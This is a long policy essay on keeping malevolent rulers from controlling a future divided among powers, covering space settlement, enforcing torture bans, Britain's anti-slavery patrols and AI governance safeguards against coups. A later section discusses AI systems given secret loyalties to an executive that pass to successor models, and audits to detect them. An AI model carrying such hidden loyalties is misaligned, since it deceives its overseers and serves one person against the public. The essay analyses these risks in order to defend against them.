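People living off Earth will need a supply of air, but the claim that this need leads to tyranny is a guess about politics. Sealed habitats are fragile, so until machines can maintain them, a few desperate engineers could threaten the ruler's air as well as their neighbours'. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* criticizes writing on space societies for drawing too little on how real governments behave. No one has lived permanently off Earth, and space station crews are carefully chosen and soon go home, so we can learn little from them about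 people born under a Martian dictator.

### Whether expansion brings war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks people should not settle space even if they become able to. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) summarises the argument of his book *Dark Skies* (2020). Deudney argues that settlers may fight over resources or fight Earth, and that anyone able to change an asteroid's orbit could use the asteroid as a weapon. He also fears totalitarian government, both on Earth and in space. He still favours some uses of space, such as satellites that monitor arms control.

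In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres extends the argument to space settlement. Torres expects scattered populations to become different species, with different minds, values and weapons. No central government could police them across such distances, and deterrence would be weak, so each would have reason to fear the others and strike first. The result could be astronomical suffering, so Torres recommends delaying settlement, perhaps forever.

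Crawford replies that states already live in dangerous anarchy on Earth. If they solve that problem, which he thinks they must do to survive, they can solve it in space too. He proposes a stronger United Nations or a world space agency first, and eventually a federation of planets with limited powers. That seems feasible within the solar system, where messages take hours at most, but it is hard to see how it would work between stars. A ruling from a federal court 100 light years away would arrive at least 200 years after someone sent the appeal.

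The wars Torres describes depend on attack being worthwhile. If defence is much easier than attack, nobody gains by striking first, and the settlements may leave one another in peace. Neither outcome is good for a cruel ruler's subjects, who could be killed in a war or left under his rule if there is peace.

### Whether defence wins between stars

MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be defence-dominant, though he isn't confident. His four main reasons concern conquest in general, but a rescue is different because the rescuers need the prisoners alive.

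Distance makes intervention harder partly because the defender could see an invasion coming. Light from a launch always arrives before the ships do. From 10 light years away, a fleet at half light speed gives the defender 10 years' warning, and one at 99% of light speed gives about five weeks. The defender might still miss the launch if the attacker hid it among ordinary industrial activity. A fleet that brakes with rockets would be easier to spot, since its exhaust would point towards its destination.

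MacAskill also argues that an attacker can't aim at targets that move unpredictably. A powerful laser would give no warning, but someone firing from 10 light years away would be using a picture 10 years old, and the beam would take 10 more years to arrive. If a habitat had changed its speed by one metre per second just after the moment shown in the picture, it would be about 630,000 km from where the attacker expected it by the time the beam arrived. Planets keep to predictable orbits, so a ruler with a palace on one would be exposed unless he moved into space.

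A ruler could also use dust to defend his star system. A one-milligram grain would hit a ship travelling at half light speed with the energy of about three tonnes of TNT. Surrounding his star with a shell of these grains, one per square metre, at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 4% of the Moon's mass. That is a large but not absurd amount for someone who controls a whole star system. He would have to keep the dust in place, though, and slower ships could still get through. Attackers might also sweep a path.

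The last reason is that a defender could threaten to destroy everything of value if someone attacked. Whether this would deter an attack depends on nerve and credibility, not physics. The threat works even better against rescuers than against conquerors, because the ruler can threaten to kill the people they have come to save.

In *war in space* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two galaxies with fully developed technology. Millidge finds that an alert defender would clearly win. For example, a defender can nudge an incoming projectile off course instead of destroying it. He thinks that defence has only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, where information is more recent and defenders get less warning.

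Some of his numbers are doubtful. He describes laser arrays thousands of kilometres wide that could hit spots a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that the beam would spread over millions of kilometres. The critic seems to be right. At a wavelength of one micrometre, an array 1,000 km wide would make a spot roughly 100 km across at 10 light years, but 24 million km across at Andromeda. To hit a 300 km target there, the array would have to be about half as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If so, attacks between galaxies would be even harder, but lasers would still be dangerous between neighbouring stars.

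In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that attack has the advantage over defence, but admits this is a minority view. JordanStone can't conceive of a defence against a self-replicating probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them, though a commenter on the post thinks people could defend themselves against such probes. JordanStone also argues that destroying things has always been easier than protecting them, citing nuclear weapons, which could wipe out any country within an hour. MacAskill argues that nuclear weapons, though destructive, favour defence because nobody wants to invade a country that has them. Even if JordanStone is right about destruction, being able to destroy a distant regime wouldn't allow anyone to free its prisoners.

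Most of JordanStone's post is about catastrophes that could end a galactic civilisation. If each of 100 million star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing one, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be over 99%. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive would be to end astronomical suffering. If so, a cruel domain that nobody can reach could endanger everyone else too. But the calculation assumes that such catastrophes are physically possible, which is doubtful for several that the post lists. For example, JordanStone puts a 20% chance on the existence of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

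### How first settlement could last

If defence does dominate, whoever settles a star system first may keep it for good. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers several ways of sharing out the stars, including "finders keepers", under which the groups with the most power when settlement begins would keep that power indefinitely, and an auction, which would favour whoever was richest then. The race could also be short, because sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. A ruler with a twentieth of the power on Earth could end up with far more than a twentieth of the stars by launching early.

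Regimes have always fallen eventually, but one could last for ever if its risk of collapse shrank fast enough. With a constant 10% chance of collapse per century, a regime has about a 0.003% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the chance is 10% in the first century and then halves every century, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. Distance can remove the risk of invasion, but the risks of mutiny, accident and a change of heart remain, and nobody knows how quickly they would fall.

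### The case for distance

Distance would also protect free communities from tyrants. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued from the late 1960s that space would let small groups escape their neighbours and governments and live as they pleased. Scattered settlements could try many ways of life, much as Nozick hoped, and no single conqueror or disaster could easily reach them all.

Suppose cruel rulers control five of 100 star systems. If attack were easy, the other 95 systems could free the people in those five, but the cruel rulers could also attack the 95. Governments on Earth have rarely gone to war to end atrocities, so conquerors might well use the ability to attack more often than rescuers would. By making attack hard, distance would then do more good than harm. This argument is strong if the cruel rulers' systems are few and thinly populated, but much weaker if those systems hold most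 of the minds. Either way, people born there would have no way out.

### What to settle before departure

Once ships leave for other stars, nobody at home can correct a mistake quickly. So the best time to protect future subjects may be while everyone is still in one solar system.

Governments could decide who may leave, for instance by refusing to let violent or fanatical leaders take charge of a mission. Whoever controls the launch sites can enforce this, but only at departure. A trip of 100 light years at half light speed would take about 173 years by the ship's own clocks, long enough for several generations of new leaders unless the first ones don't age. Later rulers would also have their own launch sites, so they could send out missions without the original government's approval. A broad power to stop people leaving is also dangerous because a malevolent ruler could use it to trap his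 subjects.

Settlers could take a **charter** that guarantees rights, including the right to leave. Without enforcement it would do little, like the powers' promise at Berlin to watch over the people of the Congo. MacAskill describes a stronger version in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Founders would train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it authority over the police and army. They would store copies of the AI in several places, and later reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't drifted from their goals. This would need no help from home, but it would need AI whose goals people can reliably fix in place and inspect, which doesn't exist yet. Any error in the constitution could also last as long as the AI did, so if the founders forgot digital minds, the AI might never protect them.

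A monitoring system that only reported abuse would be nearly useless, since help for a settlement 100 light years away would arrive 300 years after the alarm was sent. The system would have to intervene by itself. JordanStone lists what a system would need to prevent galactic catastrophes and astronomical suffering, and remarks that parts of the list basically describe God. It would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, resist every attempt to overthrow or evade it, know and observe every route to disaster, and have the power to stop anyone. It would also have to deal with any aliens it met.

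A system that only had to stop torture in one settlement could be less capable, because it wouldn't need to understand exotic physics. But if no one could overthrow it, it would control the settlement. What it enforced would then depend on the people who built it, and a fanatic could send one out to enforce his own creed.

The remaining option is to **delay** the claiming of resources in space. MacAskill suggests bans or limits, perhaps starting only when an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. He also worries that, within the solar system, a country or company could outgrow every rival without fighting by capturing much of the Sun's output, which is about a billion times what reaches the Earth. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that this could happen soon, and compares the gap between today's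 space technology and a self-replicating factory to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory.

Waiting would make little difference in the long run. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates that cosmic expansion removes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year, so a century's delay would lose one part in 50 million. A few early departures wouldn't necessarily ruin the plan either, as JordanStone points out, because later ships may be faster. A ship travelling at 1% of light speed needs 1,000 years to go 10 light years. One travelling at half light speed could leave 979 years later and still arrive first.

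Rival powers could enforce a delay in settling other stars as long as they can see one another's launches and are willing to stop them. They have a stronger motive to do this than to carry out most rescues, because each would lose if another claimed the stars first. But for the same reason, each is tempted to launch before the others, and a single fast probe that gets away could be enough to found a domain that nobody can reach in time.

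## Minimum rules enforced in every domain

A charter protects subjects only in the settlements that adopt it, and a sadistic ruler wouldn't adopt one. A more direct remedy is a very short list of prohibitions that apply in every domain, whether or not the ruler agrees. The twenty powers would stay independent and could run their economies, courts and religions as they liked. But none of them could torture anyone, or create minds in order to torment them, and an outside authority would have the right and the means to stop a ruler who tried.

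A world government could impose the same bans, but it could also make laws about almost anything else. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), some scholars use the term to mean a formal world state and others a much looser system. An authority that enforced only a few bans would do much less than a world state, though it might need an army nearly as strong.

An ordinary treaty binds only the states that join it, and they can usually leave. A party to the UN Convention against Torture can withdraw with a year's notice. International lawyers generally hold that the bans on torture and slavery bind every state anyway, including North Korea, which never joined the Convention. So a universal rule against torture already exists, but nobody has the power to make the North Korean government obey it.

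Federations do have that kind of power over the communities inside them. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Forethought cites this as a case where outward conformity eventually changed what people believed, since most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A ban on torture might also win genuine support in time. But the federal government was far stronger than the Mormons, and it used that strength against a practice few people would list among the world's worst acts. An authority strong enough to enforce minimum rules may also enforce others beyond them.

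### Who keeps the exits open

Even in theories that leave communities almost entirely alone, someone has to enforce a few rules. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined such an arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found its own society. Conservative Christians settle one island and strict libertarians another, and a community may choose an absolute monarch. A united government over all the islands, UniGov, has an army that stops them from invading one another.

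UniGov also guarantees the right to leave. Anyone can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov's capital accepts everyone. If a community uses any coercion to keep someone, UniGov burns its city. Children may not know that they can leave, so UniGov sets strict rules on how communities raise them and sends a representative to teach every child about the other islands.

UniGov has broader powers than Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* suggests. The paper presents it as a model for having only one job, protecting the right to leave, but UniGov also collects taxes, limits pollution and stops communities from broadcasting to islands that don't want to listen. It has some of these powers because a right to leave is worth little without them, which suggests that even a short list of rules requires a fairly large government.

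The wizard set up UniGov, so Alexander doesn't have to explain how it got its power or why it doesn't abuse that power. Robert Nozick, whose framework for utopia Alexander compares with his own, also set aside the problem of controlling the central authority that his framework needs. He said he had nothing special to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

Alexander doubts that his archipelago is practical. There is no empty frontier, and few people use the exit rights they already have, because they don't want to leave their friends, families and jobs. Even a perfect UniGov would do little for a digital mind that doesn't know embassies exist, so digital minds need a ban on the abuse itself.

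### What the rules would forbid

The Convention against Torture, which the UN adopted in 1984, shows how difficult it is to write such a ban. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain inflicted intentionally for purposes such as extracting information, punishment, intimidation or discrimination. An official must be involved or at least acquiesce. Pleasure isn't among the listed purposes. A court could probably find some element of intimidation in most sadistic torture, but a rule meant for the twentieth domain should cover cruelty for its own sake. The definition also excludes pain that results only from lawful sanctions, and a fanatic who makes the law could try to use this exception for the punishments he thinks sinners deserve. The drafters also weren't thinking about digital minds.

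Rulers will also interpret any definition in their own favour. The United States joined the Convention against Torture in 1994, but in 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that, under the American law implementing it, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew this advice two years later. An outside court would be less likely to excuse a ruler, but it could define torture too broadly. For example, judges from a fanatical domain might call blasphemy a form of torture because it causes believers mental pain.

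The court's ability to convict a cruel ruler would therefore depend on its voting rule. Suppose each of the twenty controllers appoints one judge, and a cruel ruler's judge always votes to acquit. If convictions had to be unanimous, that judge alone could block the ruler's conviction. If 14 votes were enough, it would take seven cruel rulers to block one. With the same made-up 5% chance for each ruler as before, the chance of seven or more is about 1 in 30,000. The court would fail more often than that, because decent governments sometimes protect cruel allies, as they have at the UN Security Council.

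### Why a cruel ruler would sign

A greedy or indifferent ruler might accept a ban on torture in return for trade or being left alone. A sadist or a fanatic would have much less reason to accept one, but either might sign a treaty he doesn't expect anyone to enforce.

More than 170 states have joined the Convention against Torture. Syria joined in 2004, and its government went on to torture prisoners on a vast scale. The Convention's committee can investigate reports of systematic torture, but investigators need a government's agreement to visit. States may also opt out of such inquiries when they join, as Syria did. In November 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Syria to prevent torture. The prisons opened about a year later because rebels overthrew the government.

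The Convention has worked better against rulers who lose power and go abroad. Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad until 1990, fled to Senegal. Belgium used the Convention to take Senegal to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012 that Senegal must prosecute or extradite him. A special court there convicted him of torture and other crimes in 2016. A ruler who never ages and never leaves his domain would have little to fear from such a prosecution.

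Researchers disagree about whether joining the Convention reduces torture. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that countries with poor records often joined, and that joining didn't appear to improve their behaviour. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over time, which made countries look worse than they were. After he corrected for this, countries that had joined tended to have better records, though that may be because less abusive governments are more willing to join.

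### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The British campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a better test of enforcement, because Britain used force. It banned its own trade in 1807, then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' trade. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

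By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had already promised to end the slave trade, but they resisted the provisions that would have made their promises effective. Britain wanted each country to accept mutual naval searches and joint courts that could condemn captured ships. It also wanted the courts to condemn ships obviously equipped to carry slaves, even if there were none on board. The equipment rule made the ban much easier to enforce, because a patrol no longer had to find slaves on a ship. A comparable rule for digital minds might forbid large computers that inspectors can't examine.

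Slave traders evaded the treaties by flying the flag of a country that had not accepted searches, often the United States. About 2.1 million enslaved people crossed the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the number freed by British patrols at some 150,000, about 7% of that total, although the navy captured some 1,600 ships and at the peak used over 14% of its fleet for the patrols.

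Britain's own trade policy also worked against the campaign. In 1846 Britain stopped charging higher duties on foreign sugar than on sugar from its colonies. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and so did the demand for slaves. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

How well coercion worked depended on whom Britain was coercing, as the table shows. The dates and outcomes come from Kaufmann and Pape.

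| Country | What Britain did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | searched its ships without permission from 1839 | Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842 |
| Brazil | burned slave ships in its harbours in 1850 | Brazil began enforcing a ban the same year |
| France | searched its ships under an 1831 agreement | French anger led to the agreement's suspension in 1845 |
| United States | claimed a right in 1841 to check ships flying its flag | Britain backed down, and the US allowed searches only in 1862 |
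| Cuba, under Spain | began acting against slavers in its waters in 1858 | Britain withdrew when the US objected, and Cuba ended imports in 1867 |

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the slave trade, mostly because Brazil and Cuba finally enforced bans under British pressure. Some historians give more weight to politics inside Brazil, including fear of slave revolts. Either way, Britain succeeded by force only against much weaker countries. None of the twenty powers would be that much stronger than the sadist, whose position would be more like that of the United States or France.

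Britain was also mostly enforcing a rule at sea. Slavery itself remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888. To end it by force, Britain would have had to occupy the plantations, which is closer to what an authority would have to do in the twentieth domain.

### What the campaign cost, and why Britain paid

About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate its economic cost at 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' development aid averaged 0.33% of their income between 1975 and 1996. The items in Kaufmann and Pape's table add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the 0.17% they list for lost exports to West Africa, which they may have already counted as part of the slave trade.

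Only 0.05% went on ships, courts and diplomacy. Most of the rest came from Britain obeying its own rule, which meant losing business in slaves and colonial goods and paying more for sugar. The costs of a ban on abusing digital minds could be split in the same way. Policing other people's computers might be fairly cheap, but a power that itself profits from mistreating digital minds would first have to give up that income.

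British voters accepted these costs largely for domestic reasons. The movement's core was Protestants outside the established church, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption for which God would punish the country. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters, and the main parties were so evenly matched that neither could safely ignore them. In 1841 a government fell after it tried to cut the duties on slave-grown sugar. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for foreigners alone will ever make a country pay so much.

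Kaufmann and Pape also question whether international cooperation helps. When several states share a burden, each begins to ask whether it is doing more than its share, whereas opposition from other countries may have made Britain more determined. So one committed power might do more for the sadist's victims than nineteen acting together. But Kaufmann and Pape warn that people elsewhere may not welcome the next country to start a moral crusade. A fanatical power might be willing to sacrifice just as much to stamp out heresy. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* draws a more cautious lesson from the campaign, that liberals should use force sparingly and look for alternatives, though these won't be easy either.

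### An enforcer strong enough to be dangerous

If no single power can force the sadist to obey, the others could set up a common army. Suppose each of the twenty domains has one unit of military strength, and conquering a domain takes three times the defender's strength. To remove the sadist, the other nineteen must give the army three units in total, or about 16% of their forces each. Each then has 0.84 units left, so the army could also conquer any one of them that fought alone, since that takes only about 2.5 units. It couldn't conquer all nineteen if they fought together, because they would still have 16 units.

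If conquest takes ten times the defender's strength, the nineteen have to hand over ten units, or 53% of their forces. The authority would then be stronger than all of them combined, with ten units to their nine. So the harder it is to conquer the sadist, the more power the others must give away to stop him.

Bryan Caplan's warning about world government applies here, since a totalitarian regime that ruled the world would have no freer neighbours to influence its future leaders. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy adds that no rival could overthrow such a regime, but puts the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at far less than 50%, even if a world government is set up. The Cato Institute objects that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet".

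In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the same chapter, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and writes that he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. But he thinks exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead people to create a world government, which might be the greater threat.

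One of his readers on Econlib replied that a carefully planned world federation would be safer than an empire that emerged by accident. Its constitution could divide power, and a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse to take more. Another reader answered that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would ignore them more readily if nobody could leave. Despots can also find enemies at home, as Stalin did.

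*The Time of Perils* (2025) makes a different case for unity, arguing that a world system of governance would significantly reduce the risk of human extinction. That could be a good reason to build one, but it wouldn't necessarily help the sadist's subjects. The paper defines such a system by its ability to settle disputes, promote cooperation and reduce competition between great powers, and a system could do all of that without interfering in how he treats them.

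A more direct reply to Caplan is that AI could make the example of freer neighbours much less threatening to a ruler. His subjects would then lose little if those neighbours disappeared, but everyone else would lose a great deal, because independent countries also protect their own people from him and from the enforcer.

Suppose again that cruel rulers hold 5% of the world on average, and that an authority would free half of their subjects but might itself become a cruel world government. The authority reduces the expected share of the world under cruel rule only if the chance of its becoming one is below about 2.6%. Caplan's 0.1% is well below this threshold and his 25% is far above it, so on his figures, whether the authority reduces that share depends largely on whether the twenty domains would remain truly independent.

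Governments could also try to keep the authority weak by separating the inspectors, the court and the army, or by letting each domain recall its own troops. These checks would make a takeover harder, but the sadist's allies could use them to block a rescue.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will rule

People may be more willing to accept such rules before they know who will hold power. Suppose a sadist has a 5% chance of controlling a domain. If he doesn't, he will be a subject with a 5% chance of having a cruel ruler. Without a ban on torture, he has a 5% chance of being free to torture others and a 4.75% chance (95% × 5%) of living under a ruler who may torture him. Even if he is purely selfish, he should favour an effective ban if being a victim would be at least 1.05 times as bad for him as torturing others would be good.

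Once he rules a secure domain, he no longer has this reason. If he is a narcissist who overrates his chances, he may not have it beforehand either. If he thinks he has a 50% chance of winning a domain, being a victim would have to be 20 times as bad as being a torturer is good for the argument to persuade him. It won't persuade a fanatic who is sure that his side will win, or who would willingly suffer for it.

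States have sometimes promised not to do things that none of them could do yet. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed not to claim the Moon as national territory, two years before anyone landed on it. But an early promise also needs early enforcement. If the powers agree on a ban now and leave the inspectors and the army for later, a sadistic ruler may be secure by the time those forces are ready.

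Early rules can also protect the wrong people. The US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and ruled out amending that clause before then. Enslaved people had no say in the clause, and digital minds would have no say in the minimum rules either. Forethought points out that designers could make digital minds that never complain, so unlike many past oppressed groups, they might never campaign for their own protection. If the list of rules is hard to change, it should at least allow later generations to extend its protection to new kinds of victims.

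Recent proposals contain parts of such a system. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists developing "fanaticism-resistant post-AGI governance frameworks" among its promising interventions, meaning forms of governance that fanatics couldn't easily capture once AI reaches or exceeds human level. The 2025 draft treaty against premature superintelligence would ban developing dangerous AI, but not tormenting minds. UN members have agreed to negotiate a convention on crimes against humanity, including systematic torture, at conferences planned for 2028 and 2029. Like the Convention against Torture, it would probably rely on states to prosecute offenders, so a ruler who controlled his country's courts would still be safe from prosecution there.

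## What work against malevolent influence adds to safeguards against concentrated power

If nobody can enforce a ban on torture in the sadist's domain, the alternative is to stop people like him from getting a domain. Some researchers already work on concentration safeguards, meant to stop any one group from using AI to seize overwhelming power. It is less clear whether these would also keep a malevolent person from controlling a twentieth of the world.

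### How much of the danger comes from takeovers

One view is that preventing takeovers removes most of the danger from malevolent people. People willing to attempt a takeover are more likely to be narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic, according to Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, and nobody would be left to restrain the winner.

The other view is that someone with only a share of power can cause severe harm, so it matters who holds each share even if nobody ever takes over.

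A example with made-up numbers shows how the two views differ. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one person takes over the world, and a 20% chance that such a person is cruel. Otherwise power stays divided among twenty controllers, each with a 5% chance of being cruel. The expected share of the world under cruel rule is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. Perfect safeguards against takeover would lower this to 5%, removing a little under half of the danger. If the person who took over had a 50% chance of being cruel, the same safeguards would lower the share from 18.5% to 5%, removing almost three-quarters of the danger. So the first view is roughly right if people who take over are far crueller than ordinary rulers, and if harm shrinks at least nearly as fast as power does.

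### Rules, audits and suppliers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mostly about seizing a single country. This is relevant to a divided world because a coup is one of the main ways a malevolent person could gain control of a domain. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. The paper's safeguards address three dangers: AI systems that obey one leader whatever he orders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and capabilities that only a few people have.

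**Rules against misuse** would require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

These rules would make it harder for a sadist to seize a decently governed country. They would do little in a country he already rules, because he controls the law that the AI would follow. The ban on firing at citizens would give his subjects some protection if he couldn't remove it, but it wouldn't stop him from torturing prisoners. Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, and it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems plausible for an ambitious executive, but less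 so for a fanatic who has been planning a revolution for years.

**Audits for secret loyalties** are meant to catch, for example, a chief executive who orders his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones, and eventually to the army's weapons. Auditors would examine the models, their training data and their training code. They could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so they could detect later tampering.

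Such audits lower the chance that a malevolent person takes over a decent country, but in the sadist's domain they would protect the sadist. Macías Nguema's rule in Equatorial Guinea ended because his nephew and other soldiers turned against him. With an automated army, and auditors to confirm that it was loyal only to him, he might have stayed in power. Measures that prevent coups keep both good and bad rulers in office, so their effect depends on who is ruling when a country adopts them.

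**Several independent suppliers** would make it harder for one company to corrupt a whole army. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several providers, and those providers to rely on AI from several developers, because a single developer that supplied them all could corrupt every provider's products.

Keeping AI power divided requires several companies at the frontier, and therefore more chief executives. If each independently had a 5% chance of being malevolent, the chance of at least one would be 5% with one company and 23% with five. But each of the five would have less power, and the others could watch a malevolent one. Where a government can inspect their data centres, having five companies is probably better than having one. Without inspection, a malevolent executive could abuse digital minds on his company's computers even if he never attempted a coup.

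### The difficulty with shared access

Sharing advanced AI widely prevents a would-be dictator from having capabilities that nobody else can match. But it also gives more people access to advanced AI, and one of them may be a sadist.

Forethought recommends different access rules for different AI capabilities. Military research should stay restricted and be supervised by several government bodies. People who secure critical systems should get the best hacking tools first, so they can fix weaknesses before others exploit them. Employees and auditors should share access to the AI that does AI research, which would make secret loyalties harder to hide. Strategic advice should usually be public. If making it public is too dangerous, several groups should still get it, including every political party and foreign governments.

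The last recommendation is awkward in a world of twenty powers, because the sadist runs a foreign government. He could use strategic advice to keep his generals loyal or to divide the countries that might invade. Forethought weighs the risk of a coup against the risk of proliferation, but its main examples of proliferation involve terrorists and foreign adversaries who would attack others. Judged against those examples, a sadist who leaves his neighbours alone could easily pass as a safe recipient.

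How people share AI affects whether they can later take it away from a sadist. If the AI runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can record what the sadist asks for and cut him off. If he has his own copy and enough chips to run it, nobody can take it back, so he has a lasting share of power. But keeping the AI on the supplier's computers also leaves the supplier with a good deal of control over everyone else, which sharing was supposed to prevent.

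In the earlier example, suppose sharing lowers the chance of a takeover from 30% to 20%. Sharing then reduces the expected share of the world under cruel rule only if cruel controllers would hold less than about 6.9% of a divided world, compared with 5% without sharing. Supervised access would probably keep their share below that limit, but giving everyone a copy might not.

### Screening leaders

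Screening is the most direct way to keep malevolent people out of power. Althaus and Baumann recommend developing tests that clever people can't cheat, perhaps based on interviews with former associates or on how someone's brain responds to another person's pain. No such test exists, according to *What is malevolence?*, an essay on how psychologists define and measure dark traits. Current questionnaires rely largely on people to report their own dark traits honestly.

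Judging character without a test is also unreliable. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but he mistakenly thought that he could trust Stalin.

The number of people a test excludes also depends on where its designers set the threshold. Estimates of adult psychopathy in *What is malevolence?* range from 1.2%, using a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, to 4.5% across all the instruments in the same review. More than 16% of about 37,000 people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. A test that barred everyone who agreed from high office would exclude about one person in six, most of whom would presumably never torture anyone.

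Even a mediocre test could help, though. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 5% of the candidates for each of twenty positions are cruel, and that a test stops 60% of the cruel candidates and wrongly stops 10% of the others. About 2.3% of those who pass are then cruel, and the chance of at least one cruel ruler among the twenty falls from 64% to 37%. About three-quarters of the people the test rejects are not cruel. But if every cruel candidate learns to cheat the test while 10% of the others still fail, the proportion of cruel people among those who pass rises to 5.5%, and everyone trusts those people more because they passed.

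A test also needs someone with the power to reject a candidate, and a dictator's son can inherit power without going through a selection process. Screening is more realistic for the heads of AI projects. Althaus and Baumann compare it to vetting for top-secret clearance, which can involve interviews with former spouses and a lie detector test. They also recommend screening the first people whose brains are emulated and the people whose feedback trains very capable AI. Choosing these people carefully could affect an enormous number of later minds. A known risk is that governments would use the tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

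### Chips, security and the character of AI

Governments can limit which regimes obtain advanced computing power without requiring anyone to pass a test. Like a chip registry, such limits are feasible now because so few companies are involved. Nvidia's chips alone made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. If these companies' governments blocked sales to a cruel regime, the regime would be much less able to abuse digital minds and watch its citizens.

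This measure conflicts with one of Forethought's suggested safeguards against concentrated power, which is to support AI development and chip production in several countries so that no single country dominates. The more countries make chips, the more likely one of them is to sell some to the sadist. Keeping production in a few places makes it easier to exclude him, but gives whoever controls those places power over everyone else. Even if the present suppliers don't abuse that power, their successors might.

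Information security causes less conflict. Forethought wants AI companies to divide development between separate teams, have several people review all code, and require more than one person's permission for access to models without safeguards. These rules should bind even the most senior executives. They would also hinder a spy trying to steal a model for a cruel regime. But an executive might cite security as a reason to keep the best systems to himself.

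Keeping cruel dispositions out of AI systems matters most if an AI itself becomes a controller. Althaus and Baumann note that sadism and psychopathy evolved in some people, presumably because these traits were sometimes useful, and worry that training many AI systems to compete with one another could produce similar traits in AI. *What is malevolence?* adds that an accident could reverse the signal that rewards good behaviour. Preventing these outcomes wouldn't stop a human sadist, who could use an AI that obeyed him but took no pleasure in cruelty.

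Developers would also have to be careful about what they removed. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler 2025) distinguishes sadism, defined as wanting more suffering for its own sake, from spite, which is wanting to frustrate what others want. Some spite may be useful, because an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to bully.

The table summarises the likely effects. "Cruel share" means the chance that a malevolent controller holds some part of a divided world.

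| Measure | Chance of a takeover | Cruel share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against misuse | lower | lower in decent countries, little change where a cruel ruler makes the law |
| Audits for secret loyalties | lower | lower in decent countries, but could protect a cruel ruler |
| Several suppliers | lower | could rise, unless governments inspect the companies |
| Shared access under supervision | lower | little change |
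| Shared copies of the most capable AI | lower | higher |
| Screening for dark traits | somewhat lower | lower if the test works and someone can reject candidates |
| Limits on computing power | could rise | lower for regimes that others have identified |
| Information security | lower if it binds executives | lower |
| Keeping cruelty out of AI | little change | lower if an AI might become a controller |

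### Buhler's case for separate work

Buhler has argued that work against malevolent control of AI isn't necessarily the same as ordinary AI governance, which he thinks mostly tries to prevent carelessness and bad decisions. A malevolent developer might deliberately cause the kind of disaster that a careless one might cause by accident, or bring about something worse than extinction. Malevolent people are also more likely to want control of AI, and they have more reason to make their rule permanent. A humble ruler would want later generations to be able to correct his mistakes, and a careless one might not plan that far ahead.

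His other main argument is that this work would be useful even if nobody learns to make AI reliably do what people want. If an AI pursues a garbled version of kind values, most of what is good about them may be lost, but a garbled version of Hitler's values could still be horrific, perhaps even worse than the original. So keeping malevolent people away from AI might limit the damage if humans lose control of it.

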